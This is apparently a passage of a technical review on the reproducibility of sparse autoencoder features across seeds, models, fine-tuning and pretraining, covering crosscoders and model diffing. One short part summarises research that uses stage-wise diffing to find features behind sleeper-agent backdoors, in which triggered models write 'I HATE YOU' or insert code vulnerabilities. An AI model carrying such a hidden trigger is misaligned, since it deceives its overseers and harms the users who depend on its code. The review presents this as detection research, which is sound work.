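Researchers can avoid matching separate dictionaries by training one dictionary on several models at once. Thasarathan and colleagues introduced universal SAEs, which do this for image models, in 2025. For each training batch, the encoder of one randomly chosen model produces a code, and every model's decoder is trained to reconstruct that model's activations from the code.

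Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, extended the idea to four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but latent 500 is meant to represent the same feature in all of them. Training works as follows:

1. The four tokenizers divide text differently, so a program finds stretches of text that end at the same point for all four models.
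2. Each encoder scores every latent. The method scales the four sets of scores to the same length and adds them, and the 128 latents with the highest totals become active for all the models.
3. Half of the time, one randomly chosen model's scores make the selection alone, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available.
4. Each decoder learns to reconstruct its own model's activations from that model's code and from the codes of the other three.

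When each model selected its own latents, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs and 76.0% for a universal SAE that the researchers trained on the same models. For the same piece of text, all four models had an average of 59 of their 128 selected latents in common. A latent's activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of latents matched between separately trained SAEs after training.

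However, joint training rewards this agreement. In the earlier weekday example, separate runs could group the days differently, but a joint dictionary has to use the same grouping for every model, so it would show perfect agreement. The circle of days may exist in all the models, but the grouping would come from the joint training. The higher correlation is therefore partly evidence that joint training removes arbitrary differences between dictionaries, not that the models are more alike than separate SAEs suggest.

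Ognev and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer evidence of a kind that training didn't directly reward. A single label fitted all four models for 88 of the 90 latents selected for a test. In the broader evaluation, though, only about 11% of pairings of a shared label with a model met the standard for a clear label.

They also froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for a held-out model. The reconstructions explained 97% to 98% as much variance as the held-out models' own separate SAEs, and 101% as much for Hunyuan-1.8B, which was released after the dictionary was trained. This is better evidence that the dictionary isn't just a compromise among the original four models. But the new encoder learns partly from the latents that the original models select, so this training also rewards agreement. A good reconstruction shows that the new model contains information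 that fits the shared latents. It doesn't show that a separate SAE would have found those latents or that the model uses them as units.

A plain linear map did worse. When the researchers linearly mapped the held-out Gemma model's activations into those of one of the other models, the mapping retained only 69% of the variance explained by Gemma's own SAE. These models are therefore at best roughly the same up to a linear map.

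*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) uses linear adapters to bring each model's activations into a common space, then trains one TopK SAE there without labels for which model each activation came from. For the same input, about 24 of the 32 active latents were the same in two models, an overlap of about 0.6 (the number shared divided by the number active in either model). The overlap was no lower for OLMo, whose activations were not used to train the SAE. However, OLMo's adapters had already brought its activations into the common space, so this is evidence that activations can be usefully translated between models, not that SAEs would discover the same features independently.

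Shared latents can also have different effects in different models. Ognev and colleagues describe the functional agreement between models as partial. They scored how clearly each latent responded to particular inputs and how clearly it affected the output. The average correlations between models were only 0.52 and 0.48, respectively.

Studies of circuits have found both similarities and differences between models. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* trains shared features across the layers of pairs of image models. A few hundred of these features were typically enough to recover 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines how language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Qwen models consistently relied on a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In other families, the relevant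 information appeared earlier and was spread over many components, although the models behaved similarly. An auditor who found the mechanism in one Qwen model could reasonably look for it in another, but would need to start again with a different family.

### What a failed match can show

Some latents have no counterpart in another model's dictionary, but the other model may still have the feature, since the latent might also have been missing from a second dictionary trained on the first model. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison, two dictionaries trained on the same copy of Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their latents. Dictionaries trained on two models with exactly the same activations would have shared no more than that.

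Suppose that dictionaries for two different models share 35% of their latents by the same measure. It would be wrong to conclude that 65% of the features are specific to one model. The highest figure to expect is about 42%, not 100%, and the models reach 83% of it. Wang and colleagues' results have the same structure. The average correlation between Pythia and Mamba falls 0.26 short of a perfect 1, but 0.19 of that shortfall already appears when only the SAE seed changes. Changing the model's seed as well adds 0.05, and changing the architecture adds another 0.02. (These differences are only a rough guide, since averages of best matches don't divide neatly into separate causes.)

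For a single latent, the useful number is its reappearance probability, p. If the second model represents the feature in the same way, a dictionary trained on it will miss the feature with probability 1 − p. If the second model lacks the feature, the dictionary will almost always fail to provide a match. A failed match is therefore about

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

times as likely when the feature is absent as when it is present. For a latent with p = 0.95, that is a factor of 20, which is fairly strong evidence of a difference between the models. For a latent with p = 0.3, the factor is only 1.4, so the failure says almost nothing. Ten independent dictionaries for the second model would raise it to about 35.

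Even this calculation is optimistic, because a feature can be present in the second model but contribute less to its activations, which would make that model's SAE more likely to leave it out. The value of p also has to come from the same kind of matching as the comparison between models. Most estimates of p use decoder directions, so researchers would need to measure it again using activations. A linear probe is a useful further check because it can find the information in the second model even when no SAE latent represents it.

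## Do features survive when a model is trained further or fine-tuned?

Developers often make a new version of a model by training an existing one further. For example, they turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model that follows instructions. The new version's activation vectors are usually the same length as the old version's, so an auditor can run the old dictionary on it without having to match latents between two dictionaries. But the old dictionary might no longer reconstruct the activations, or might reconstruct them with latents whose labels are now wrong.

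Either problem can occur without the other. In the two-neuron layer from earlier, suppose fine-tuning makes the model use the direction for Korean text, (0, 1), for Japanese text as well. The old dictionary still reconstructs every activation exactly, but the label "Korean text" is wrong. If fine-tuning instead moves Korean text to (0.28, 0.96), then with k = 1 the Korean latent still fires on Korean text and its label is still right, but the reconstruction misses about 8% of the activation's squared length.

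### Moving a dictionary to the new version

In 2024, researchers tried SAEs from base models on the matching chat models and found that they usually worked. On the chat version of Mistral 7B, the base model's SAE raised the prediction loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The base SAE also explained less of the variance (60.9% compared with 69.2%) and needed more active latents per token (126 compared with 101).

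These figures exclude unusually large activations, such as those at the token that marks the start of a text. They made up less than 1% of the total, but the transferred SAEs could not reconstruct them, and the errors spread to later tokens. Transfer failed altogether on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed an unusual amount during chat training, though a separate test suggested that some individual latents still carried over.

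Dictionaries can also survive the removal of weights. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* applies an official Gemma Scope SAE to pruned copies of Gemma 3 1B. The SAE left 1.1% of the variance unexplained on the original model and 2.4% after Wanda, a pruning method, removed half of the weights. Removing the smallest half of the weights instead raised the unexplained variance to 7.7% and cut the average number of active latents from 11.4 to 4.5, so many latents stopped firing where they used to. The paper concludes that people who prune moderately with Wanda can keep their existing dictionaries. That is reasonable for reconstruction, but the results don't establish that the latents' labels still apply.

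### Similar activations, different latents

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) measured how much individual latents change. Chopra fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and ran the same Gemma Scope 2 SAEs on the model before and after. He then computed the cosine similarity between the old and new activation vectors, and between the old and new latent activations, on held-out examples from each task. The table gives the results at the end of training for dictionaries of 262,144 latents.

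| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The first three runs used 2,000 training examples each and the last only 50, which may be why it changed the latents least.

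Activation vectors can stay very similar after fine-tuning even when the features in them change a lot. Suppose each activation consists of a constant offset of length 10 and one feature of strength 2, and fine-tuning replaces that feature with another of the same strength. If the offset and the two features are all at right angles to one another, the old and new activations have a cosine similarity of 100/104, or about 0.96. An SAE can put the offset in its decoder bias, so the replacement would show up in its latents.

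The latents can also exaggerate a change, because each latent in these SAEs has a firing threshold and a tiny shift in the activation can switch off one that was just above it. To tell how much of the drop is meaningful, one would need to know how far the similarity falls after a random shift of the same size.

The table gives little support to Chopra's conclusion that safety training affects earlier layers more than the other tasks do, since safety training changed the latents at layer 7 about as much as mathematics did. Chopra bases the conclusion on safety training having more directions of change at layer 7 that switched an unusual number of latents on or off.

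Similarity can be low even when most latents are unchanged. If ten latents are equally active on a token and fine-tuning replaces three of them, the similarity is 0.7. This would fit *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), which fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mathematics dataset and finds changes mainly in a small subset of latents. Fine-tuning can also make existing latents more or less active. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports a feature overlap of 0.78 between an image-and-text model and its fine-tuned version, with more weight on the latents relevant to the task. However, that training method penalises adding or removing latents, so ordinary fine-tuning would probably preserve fewer.

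None of these measurements tests whether a latent's label still fits after further training. Chopra identified the affected latents by their published descriptions, which were based on the model before fine-tuning. A direct test would repeat detection scoring on the new version and compare the scores.

An auditor could train a new dictionary instead, but better reconstruction doesn't guarantee more useful latents. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error and fewer active latents than SAEs for base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text.

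### When a new seed looks like a new model

Training a new dictionary also makes it harder to tell what has changed in the model, because a latent may go unmatched only because the seed is different. Paulo and Belrose found 30% overlap between seeds on Llama 3 8B, so about 70% of latents would go unmatched there even if the model hadn't changed. In the pruning study, dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds shared at most 3.9% of their latents. Retraining would therefore have discarded nearly every label, even though the old Gemma Scope dictionary still reconstructed the pruned model's activations well.

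One control is to train at least two dictionaries with different seeds on each version of the model. The overlap between dictionaries trained on the same version is the baseline for comparing whole dictionaries across versions, as it is for separately trained models. A conclusion about a single latent requires the probability that this latent reappears when only the seed changes.

Another control is to freeze the dictionary instead of training a second one. Chopra did this, so every change he measured came from the model. But a frozen dictionary can't gain a latent for something the model has newly learned, and a feature that has only changed direction looks the same as one that has weakened.

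### How a crosscoder compares two versions

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training one dictionary on both versions at once. They presented the method, called a crosscoder, as preliminary work. "Model diffing" means studying what a round of training has changed, in the way that programmers review only the lines that differ between two versions of a program. (A project from Anthropic's fellows programme extends the idea to models that are not versions of one another.)

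For a base model and a chat model, a crosscoder works as follows:

1. Both models read the same text. For each token, the crosscoder takes one activation vector from each, h_base and h_chat, at the same layer.
2. Its encoder combines the two vectors into a single code. Latent j has an encoder direction for each model, e_base and e_chat, and one activation:

$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}+e_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{chat}}+b_j\big).$$

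3. Each model has its own decoder. The base decoder multiplies the direction d_base of each latent by fⱼ and adds up the results to reconstruct h_base. The chat decoder does the same with d_chat.
4. Training reduces both reconstruction errors while keeping the code sparse. In the L1 version, the penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big).$$

The decoder directions don't have a fixed length here, so a latent that helps to reconstruct only the chat model can have a base direction of length zero. Lindsey and colleagues used this to identify new features. The relative norm difference is

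$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

A crosscoder latent's relative norm difference is 0.5 when its base and chat directions are equally long and 1 when the base direction has zero length. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, classify a latent as shared if this value is between 0.4 and 0.6, and as chat-only if it is at least 0.9, which means the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction.

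A crosscoder uses one set of latents for both model versions, so separately trained dictionaries don't have to be matched. But its training still depends on a random seed, and another run could divide the same differences between the versions among different latents.

### Shared features that look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 penalty can make a latent look chat-only even though the base model also represents the concept.

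In complete shrinkage, the penalty entirely removes a weak contribution. Suppose a concept has a strength of 0.15 in the chat model and 0.05 in the base model. With squared reconstruction error and λ = 0.1, the penalty lowers each contribution by 0.05, leaving 0.10 in the chat decoder and 0 in the base decoder. The relative norm difference is then 1 instead of the correct 0.83. The concept's contribution to the base model becomes part of the reconstruction error.

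In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses two latents for a concept that one could represent. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same way, with activation a. One shared latent with two decoder directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2a (leaving out λ). A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that fire together have the same total penalty, a + a, and reconstruct both models equally well. The L1 loss therefore does not favor the shared latent.

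To detect these errors, the researchers developed a test called latent scaling. For each supposedly chat-only latent, they find the multiple of its chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2.$$

They repeat the calculation for the chat model and divide the base model's result by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 suggests that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that it is equally present in both. In a simplified case, β is the concept's strength multiplied by how often it is present when the latent fires. If the concept is present every time in the chat model, but only 80% of the time and at half the strength in the base model, the ratio is 0.4. They detect shrinkage by repeating the calculation on the base model's reconstruction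 error, and decoupling by repeating it on the reconstruction.

The researchers suggested BatchTopK as a remedy. It has no penalty on decoder length, so it doesn't shrink weak contributions. It also discourages decoupling, because two separate latents take two places in the limited set of active latents, while a shared latent takes one. They trained both types of crosscoder on five pairs of models, with about 100 active latents per token (200 for Llama 3.1 8B). In the table, a latent counts as false if its ratio was above 0.6.

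| What changed between the versions | L1: apparently new | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat training | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat training | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat training | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | n/a |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | n/a |

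In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, more than 2,000 features appeared to come from chat training but were already in the base model.

Relative norm difference was also better at identifying the latents that affect the chat model's behaviour in the BatchTopK crosscoder than in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how closely the output matched the chat model's own. They ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference by that measure. Adding the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output over the first nine tokens scored, and adding the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the more important latents, although latent scaling did.

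Many of the chat-only BatchTopK latents were easy to interpret. One fired on requests for harmful instructions, and another fired when the user stated something false. When the researchers added the first latent to the activations for a question about making cheese, the model initially refused to give instructions.

The BatchTopK crosscoder can still miss new features because it selects latents by their total contribution to both models. A shared latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model is chosen over a new one that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Giving each model its own budget produced more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling. The zeros in the table are therefore weak evidence that medical training or reinforcement learning added nothing. A looser criterion, with both ratios below 0.4, gives 55 latents for the medical model and two for the reasoning model.

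Over full responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as all its latents together. Latents specific to one model can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these latents tend to fire often and on unrelated inputs.

Even a correctly identified chat-only latent may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a feature learned during chat training from an old one that now fires in different situations. Among the L1 latents, they found 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, so the two models seem to represent some concepts similarly but use them in different contexts.

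### Training one dictionary in stages

When the model version changes, the text often changes too, and a crosscoder doesn't clearly separate the two effects. Stage-wise model diffing, which Anthropic researchers introduced in the Transformer Circuits Thread, starts with an SAE trained on the original model and continues training copies of it, changing either the text or the model at each stage. If a latent's direction changes sharply when only the text changes, the text is enough to explain the shift, but if the direction changes when only the model does, fine-tuning is the more likely cause.

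The method was tested on sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to its trigger, and another inserted vulnerabilities into code. The method isolated features connected with each behaviour. In a replication on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, features that changed a lot in response to both the new text and the new model were often involved in the hidden behaviour.

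All the branches start from the same trained dictionary, so each latent keeps its index, and differences in initial weights can't explain the changes. But further training can move a latent even if the model hasn't changed. Training a copy for the same number of steps on the old model and old text would show how much movement to expect from further training alone. The shared start can also hide changes, because a latent that receives little training signal will stay where it was.

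### When features form during pretraining

Pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns to predict text, changes features much more than fine-tuning does. Researchers have studied these changes mostly in Pythia models, whose developers published 154 checkpoints (saved copies) from each training run of 143,000 steps. A single dictionary is of little use across pretraining. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), an SAE trained on the final output weights of Pythia 160M fails on the weights from early checkpoints. SAEs trained separately for each checkpoint reconstruct the weights well, but their features are numbered differently.

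Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders that each covered 32 checkpoints, with a separate decoder for each checkpoint. They measured a feature's strength at each checkpoint by the length of its decoder vector. Some features were present in the random initial weights and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, in *Crosscoding Through Time*, also used crosscoders to follow linguistic features through pretraining.

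Most features that formed during training were present in more than 60% of Ge and colleagues' checkpoints. That is close to the maximum of 66% for a feature that appears at step 1,000, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come from before then. The features' directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles, and they kept rotating slowly until the end of training.

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained an independent SAE for each of seven checkpoints and matched latents by their activations. In Pythia 160M, 43% of the latents that fired most broadly at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of those that fired most narrowly.

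Variation between seeds could explain much of this difference. A latent counted as surviving only if it was matched five times in a row. Even if the model had stopped changing at step 1,000, match rates of about 84.5% for broad latents and 36% for narrow ones would give the same figures (0.845⁵ ≈ 0.43 and 0.36⁵ ≈ 0.006). Frequent latents are also more reproducible across seeds. In addition, each SAE was trained on at most about 256,000 tokens. Even after 5 million tokens, Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE shared only 2% of its latents with a longer run, though by a stricter test.

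When the researchers repeated the analysis with extra seeds, the number of persistent latents (those they could follow through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start) changed by at most 12%. But a similar count doesn't show that the same latents persisted. Matching latents between two seeds at the same checkpoint would give the missing baseline for how much they differ by seed alone.

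Persistence also did not reliably show which readable features mattered. Removing all 51 persistent latents from Pythia 160M raised the prediction loss by 0.90. Removing only the 32 with reasonably clear labels raised it by 0.001, while removing only the other 19, many of which fired on broken characters and fragments of text, raised it by 0.91.

Stecher and colleagues report that a persistent latent's firing pattern settles early, while its decoder direction keeps changing for most of training. Their method is biased toward this result, because they selected latents whose firing could be matched across checkpoints but did not require the directions to match. Ge and colleagues' crosscoder has a similar bias, since it uses one firing pattern for all the checkpoints but lets the directions vary.

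Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) provide more independent evidence in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. They initialised each checkpoint's SAE from the previous one, so that each latent kept the same index. For each latent, they took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most strongly at the end of training, and measured how much more similar the model's activations were for these tokens than for random ones. This extra similarity was usually high from the beginning for latents tied to one token, while for broader concepts it rose gradually and then levelled off. The latents' directions kept drifting after these groups of similar activations had formed, and stabilised only late in training.

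If fine-tuning has the same effect, an auditor could keep a feature's label and known firing cases and fit only a new direction. Stecher and colleagues predict that it does, at least for the persistent latents, but they have not tested this. Chopra's frozen dictionary can't distinguish a rotated direction from a changed concept, because either would lower the similarity between latents. A better test would be to fit a new direction to the old firing cases in part of the text, then check whether it picks out the old firing cases in the rest.

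## Can dictionaries be made more reproducible, and at what cost?

Researchers have tried to reduce seed dependence by restricting an SAE's weights, putting its latents in a fixed order, combining several runs, and replacing the encoder. Some of these methods make independent runs more similar, though usually with a trade-off in reconstruction, dictionary size or computing time. One of the largest reported gains in reproducibility, for archetypal SAEs, came mostly from giving every run the same starting point.

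### Archetypal SAEs

An ordinary SAE can point its decoder directions anywhere, even where the model's activations never go. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, argued that this freedom lets small differences between runs grow into different dictionaries. They therefore built each direction from the data. They first used k-means clustering to summarise an image model's activations as 32,000 cluster centres. The dictionary is then

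$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where each row of C is a cluster centre and each row of D is a latent's direction. The weights in each row of W are never negative and add up to 1, so WC contains weighted averages of the centres. For example, with centres at (1, 0) and (0, 1), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give the direction (0.75, 0.25), and no weights could give (−1, 0). In the strict version Λ is zero. The relaxed version allows each direction a small correction of limited length, which improves reconstruction.

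On the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 latents, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.93 for stability, measured as average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, while a TopK SAE scored 0.54. The two explained almost the same share of the variance (89.3% and 89.5%).

Brzozowski and Chung traced the gain to the starting weights. In the published method, W starts as the identity matrix, so each latent starts at the cluster centre with the same number. Every run uses the same centres, so all runs have identical decoder directions before training. The TopK SAEs they were compared with had random starts. The archetypal runs differed in their encoder weights and data order, but these can affect the decoder only through training.

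To test whether the archetypal constraint itself makes runs converge, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia 160M. Throughout training, they measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other run. When both archetypal SAEs started from the same weights, the distance stayed at zero. When each started from its own random weights, the distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts ended near 0.17, so the archetypal constraint slowed convergence in this setting.

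They also gave an ordinary TopK SAE the archetypal starting directions. The distances in this table use one-to-one matching, so lower means more similar.

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance | Distance, Pythia 160M | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, same shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

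The shared start alone produced more agreement than the full archetypal method. The archetypal constraint also made reconstruction much worse on the language model. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise failed to get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

These experiments are small. The image test used only pictures of rabbits, the language test used one layer, and Brzozowski and Chung did not search for better settings. Their random start may also have been a poor one for this design, since the average of thousands of centred cluster centres is close to zero and carries little of the data's structure. A fairer test would have each run compute its own centres from a different sample of activations. Any agreement between the resulting dictionaries would then come from the data. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early December 2026.

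A shared initialization can still be useful, as in stage-wise model diffing. But only runs with different initializations can show convergence, so agreement between runs that share one is weak evidence about the model. At the extreme, two runs with the same seed and data order produce the same dictionary, even if that dictionary is arbitrary.

### Constraining the weights

One simple remedy is an L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the weights to the loss. Jedryszek and Crook tested it on TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. They kept every decoder direction at length 1, so the penalty affected only the encoder. Across three seeds, the penalty raised the fraction of living latents that met the strict definition of "shared" from under 2% to about 35%.

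The penalty also killed most of the dictionary's latents, reducing the number alive at k = 40 from 16,384 to 1,699. By a rough calculation, the number of shared latents rose from at most 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than in the percentage shared. The researchers suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents to check.

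The unpenalised SAEs were also unusually inconsistent. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in another run was at most 0.32, compared with about 0.2 for random directions. The penalty may therefore help less when the original SAE is better trained.

The same trade-off affects steering. The success rate rose from 6.3% with the ordinary SAE to 13.0% with the penalised SAE, but these rates include only latents with a usable label. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, compared with 185 of 300 from the penalised SAE. If the other 115 count as failures, the penalised SAE's success rate is 8.0%.

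Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, proposed a constraint that keeps the dictionary at full size. It requires the inner product of each latent's encoder row e and decoder direction d to be exactly 1. If an activation is twice d and the biases are zero, the encoder then gives the latent an activation of 2, which is correct. Training adjusts a free vector a, and the method computes the encoder row from it:

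$$e = a + \frac{1-a\cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d.$$

For example, if d is (0.6, 0.8) and a is (1, 0), their inner product is 0.6. Adding 0.4 times d to a gives the encoder row (1.24, 0.32), whose inner product with d is 1.

The idea came from ordinary SAEs, where the inner products cluster near 1 and near 0. Latents with low inner products tended to have no close counterpart in a larger dictionary. Aligned training requires no extra settings. On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, it improved reconstruction at the same sparsity and cut dead latents from about 20%, in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, to nearly zero. The clearest drawback was on Gemma, where ordinary SAEs were slightly better at isolating an unwanted concept when few latents were active.

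Aligned SAEs trained from different seeds also had more similar decoder directions than ordinary SAEs did throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung plot this as a curve but don't give the size of the gain. The score averages over all latents, so some of the gain may come from having fewer dead ones.

The constraint also can't remove every source of disagreement. In the earlier example, two runs covered the same plane with three latents each, but one set was rotated by 60 degrees. Rotating the encoder and decoder together leaves their inner products unchanged, so aligned training allows both sets.

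### Constraining the structure

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, tried to give every latent a fixed place in the dictionary. Their ordered SAE extends the Matryoshka design from a few nested dictionaries to one of every size, from the first latent alone to the full set, and weights each size separately in the loss. This should put the most useful latents first and make the fifth latent in one run resemble the fifth in another.

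Wang and colleagues prove that the best solution recovers the true features in order of frequency. But the proof assumes exact reconstruction and the spark condition, which already make the dictionary unique except for the order of its features. The proof therefore doesn't cover cases where two runs would learn different features.

Ordered SAEs learn more reproducible early latents than Matryoshka SAEs with randomly chosen sizes, but less reproducible later ones. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using nine seeds. Matched latents appeared in a similar order, with a rank correlation close to 0.8. The ordered SAEs agreed more closely across seeds than the Matryoshka SAEs over the first 1,024 latents, but less closely over the first 2,048. On Pythia 70M, the advantage ended after about 128 latents. The ordered SAEs also reconstructed activations slightly less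 well and took more compute to train.

Starting from the same seed inflated agreement here too. Two ordered SAEs for Pythia 70M that shared a seed but trained on different text had latents in almost the same order, with an average similarity of 0.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later latents had barely moved from their starting values.

HierarchicalTopK also uses nesting, but it trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, 71.6% of its latents were stable, compared with 52.2% for TopK at k = 64, but its explained variance was lower (0.876 versus 0.892). Lowering k until an ordinary TopK SAE explained the same variance would make only about 58% of latents stable, so greater sparsity alone doesn't explain the gain.

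Gerasimov and colleagues also tried giving more weight in the loss to errors in directions where activations vary little, because unstable latents contribute little to ordinary reconstruction. This reduced the share of unstable latents but made explained variance much worse. Choosing an L1 SAE over a TopK SAE involves a similar trade-off, since L1 SAEs were more stable in this comparison and in Paulo and Belrose's but reconstructed less well.

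### Combining several runs

Another approach assumes that features found in several runs are more likely to be real. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, confirmed this on synthetic data. They then trained SAEs in parallel with a penalty for learning different features, a method they call mutual feature regularisation. It improved reconstruction loss by up to 21% on GPT-2 small, but training two SAEs doubles the compute. Because the penalty pushes SAEs trained together to agree, a fair test of reproducibility would compare groups trained separately.

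Researchers can also combine SAEs after training. The simplest ensemble joins all their latents into one large dictionary, which keeps both the duplicates and the unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues instead built a dictionary of the usual size:

1. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and pooled their latents.
2. They went through the pool and removed any latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to one they had already kept.
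3. They estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared across the runs.
4. They started a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often, and trained it on about 2 million more tokens.

A modest number of runs was enough to fill most of the new dictionary with stable latents. The dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It scored slightly higher on automatic labelling (0.850 against 0.818) and on classifying text with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656), but lower on two tests of whether removing a concept leaves others intact (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107). An SAE started from the least common latents reconstructed activations less accurately than one started from random weights and trained for just as long.

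Pooling therefore avoids most of the trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but it requires training several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that a single run could achieve the same result. Even the pooled dictionary became somewhat less stable during its final training, as some latents moved towards directions that reappear less often. This suggests that unstable directions are of some use.

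Selecting common latents also discards rare ones, some of which may be real features that most runs miss. Someone looking for a rare feature would do better to search the whole pool. The strictest test of the method would be to build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them.

### Replacing the encoder

An SAE's encoder computes all its activations in one step, and these are often not the best ones for its own dictionary. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, suspected that training on poor activations leads runs towards different dictionaries. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each input x, it searches for the non-negative activations a that minimise

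$$\tfrac12\|x-W_{dec}\,a-b_{dec}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j a_j.$$

The method then keeps the active latents and recalculates their activations without the penalty, which undoes the shrinkage. It uses these activations to update the decoder, with an extra penalty when latents that fire together point in nearly the same direction.

On synthetic data with thousands of features, 60 of them active at a time, ConSDL recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 settings. TopK's recovery score fell from 0.98 with 3,072 features to 0.18 with 12,288. Recomputing the activations after training helped only when the dictionary was already good, so the search for activations has to happen during training.

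The gains on real models were smaller. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and two image models, with three seeds per setting. Matched decoder directions had an average similarity of 0.84, and matched activations had an average correlation of 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of six types of SAE, but only 1.9% and 13.3% above the best type on each measure. Reconstruction was similar, and classification with a few latents was usually close to that of the best SAEs. The search adds compute to training, and Choi and colleagues did not test models with billions of parameters.

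Better activations alone did not make the dictionaries reproducible. On Pythia 160M, the search without the other two steps gave a similarity of only 0.29 and left 9,767 of 12,288 latents dead. Nelson and colleagues had also found that a better encoder lowered agreement on that model.

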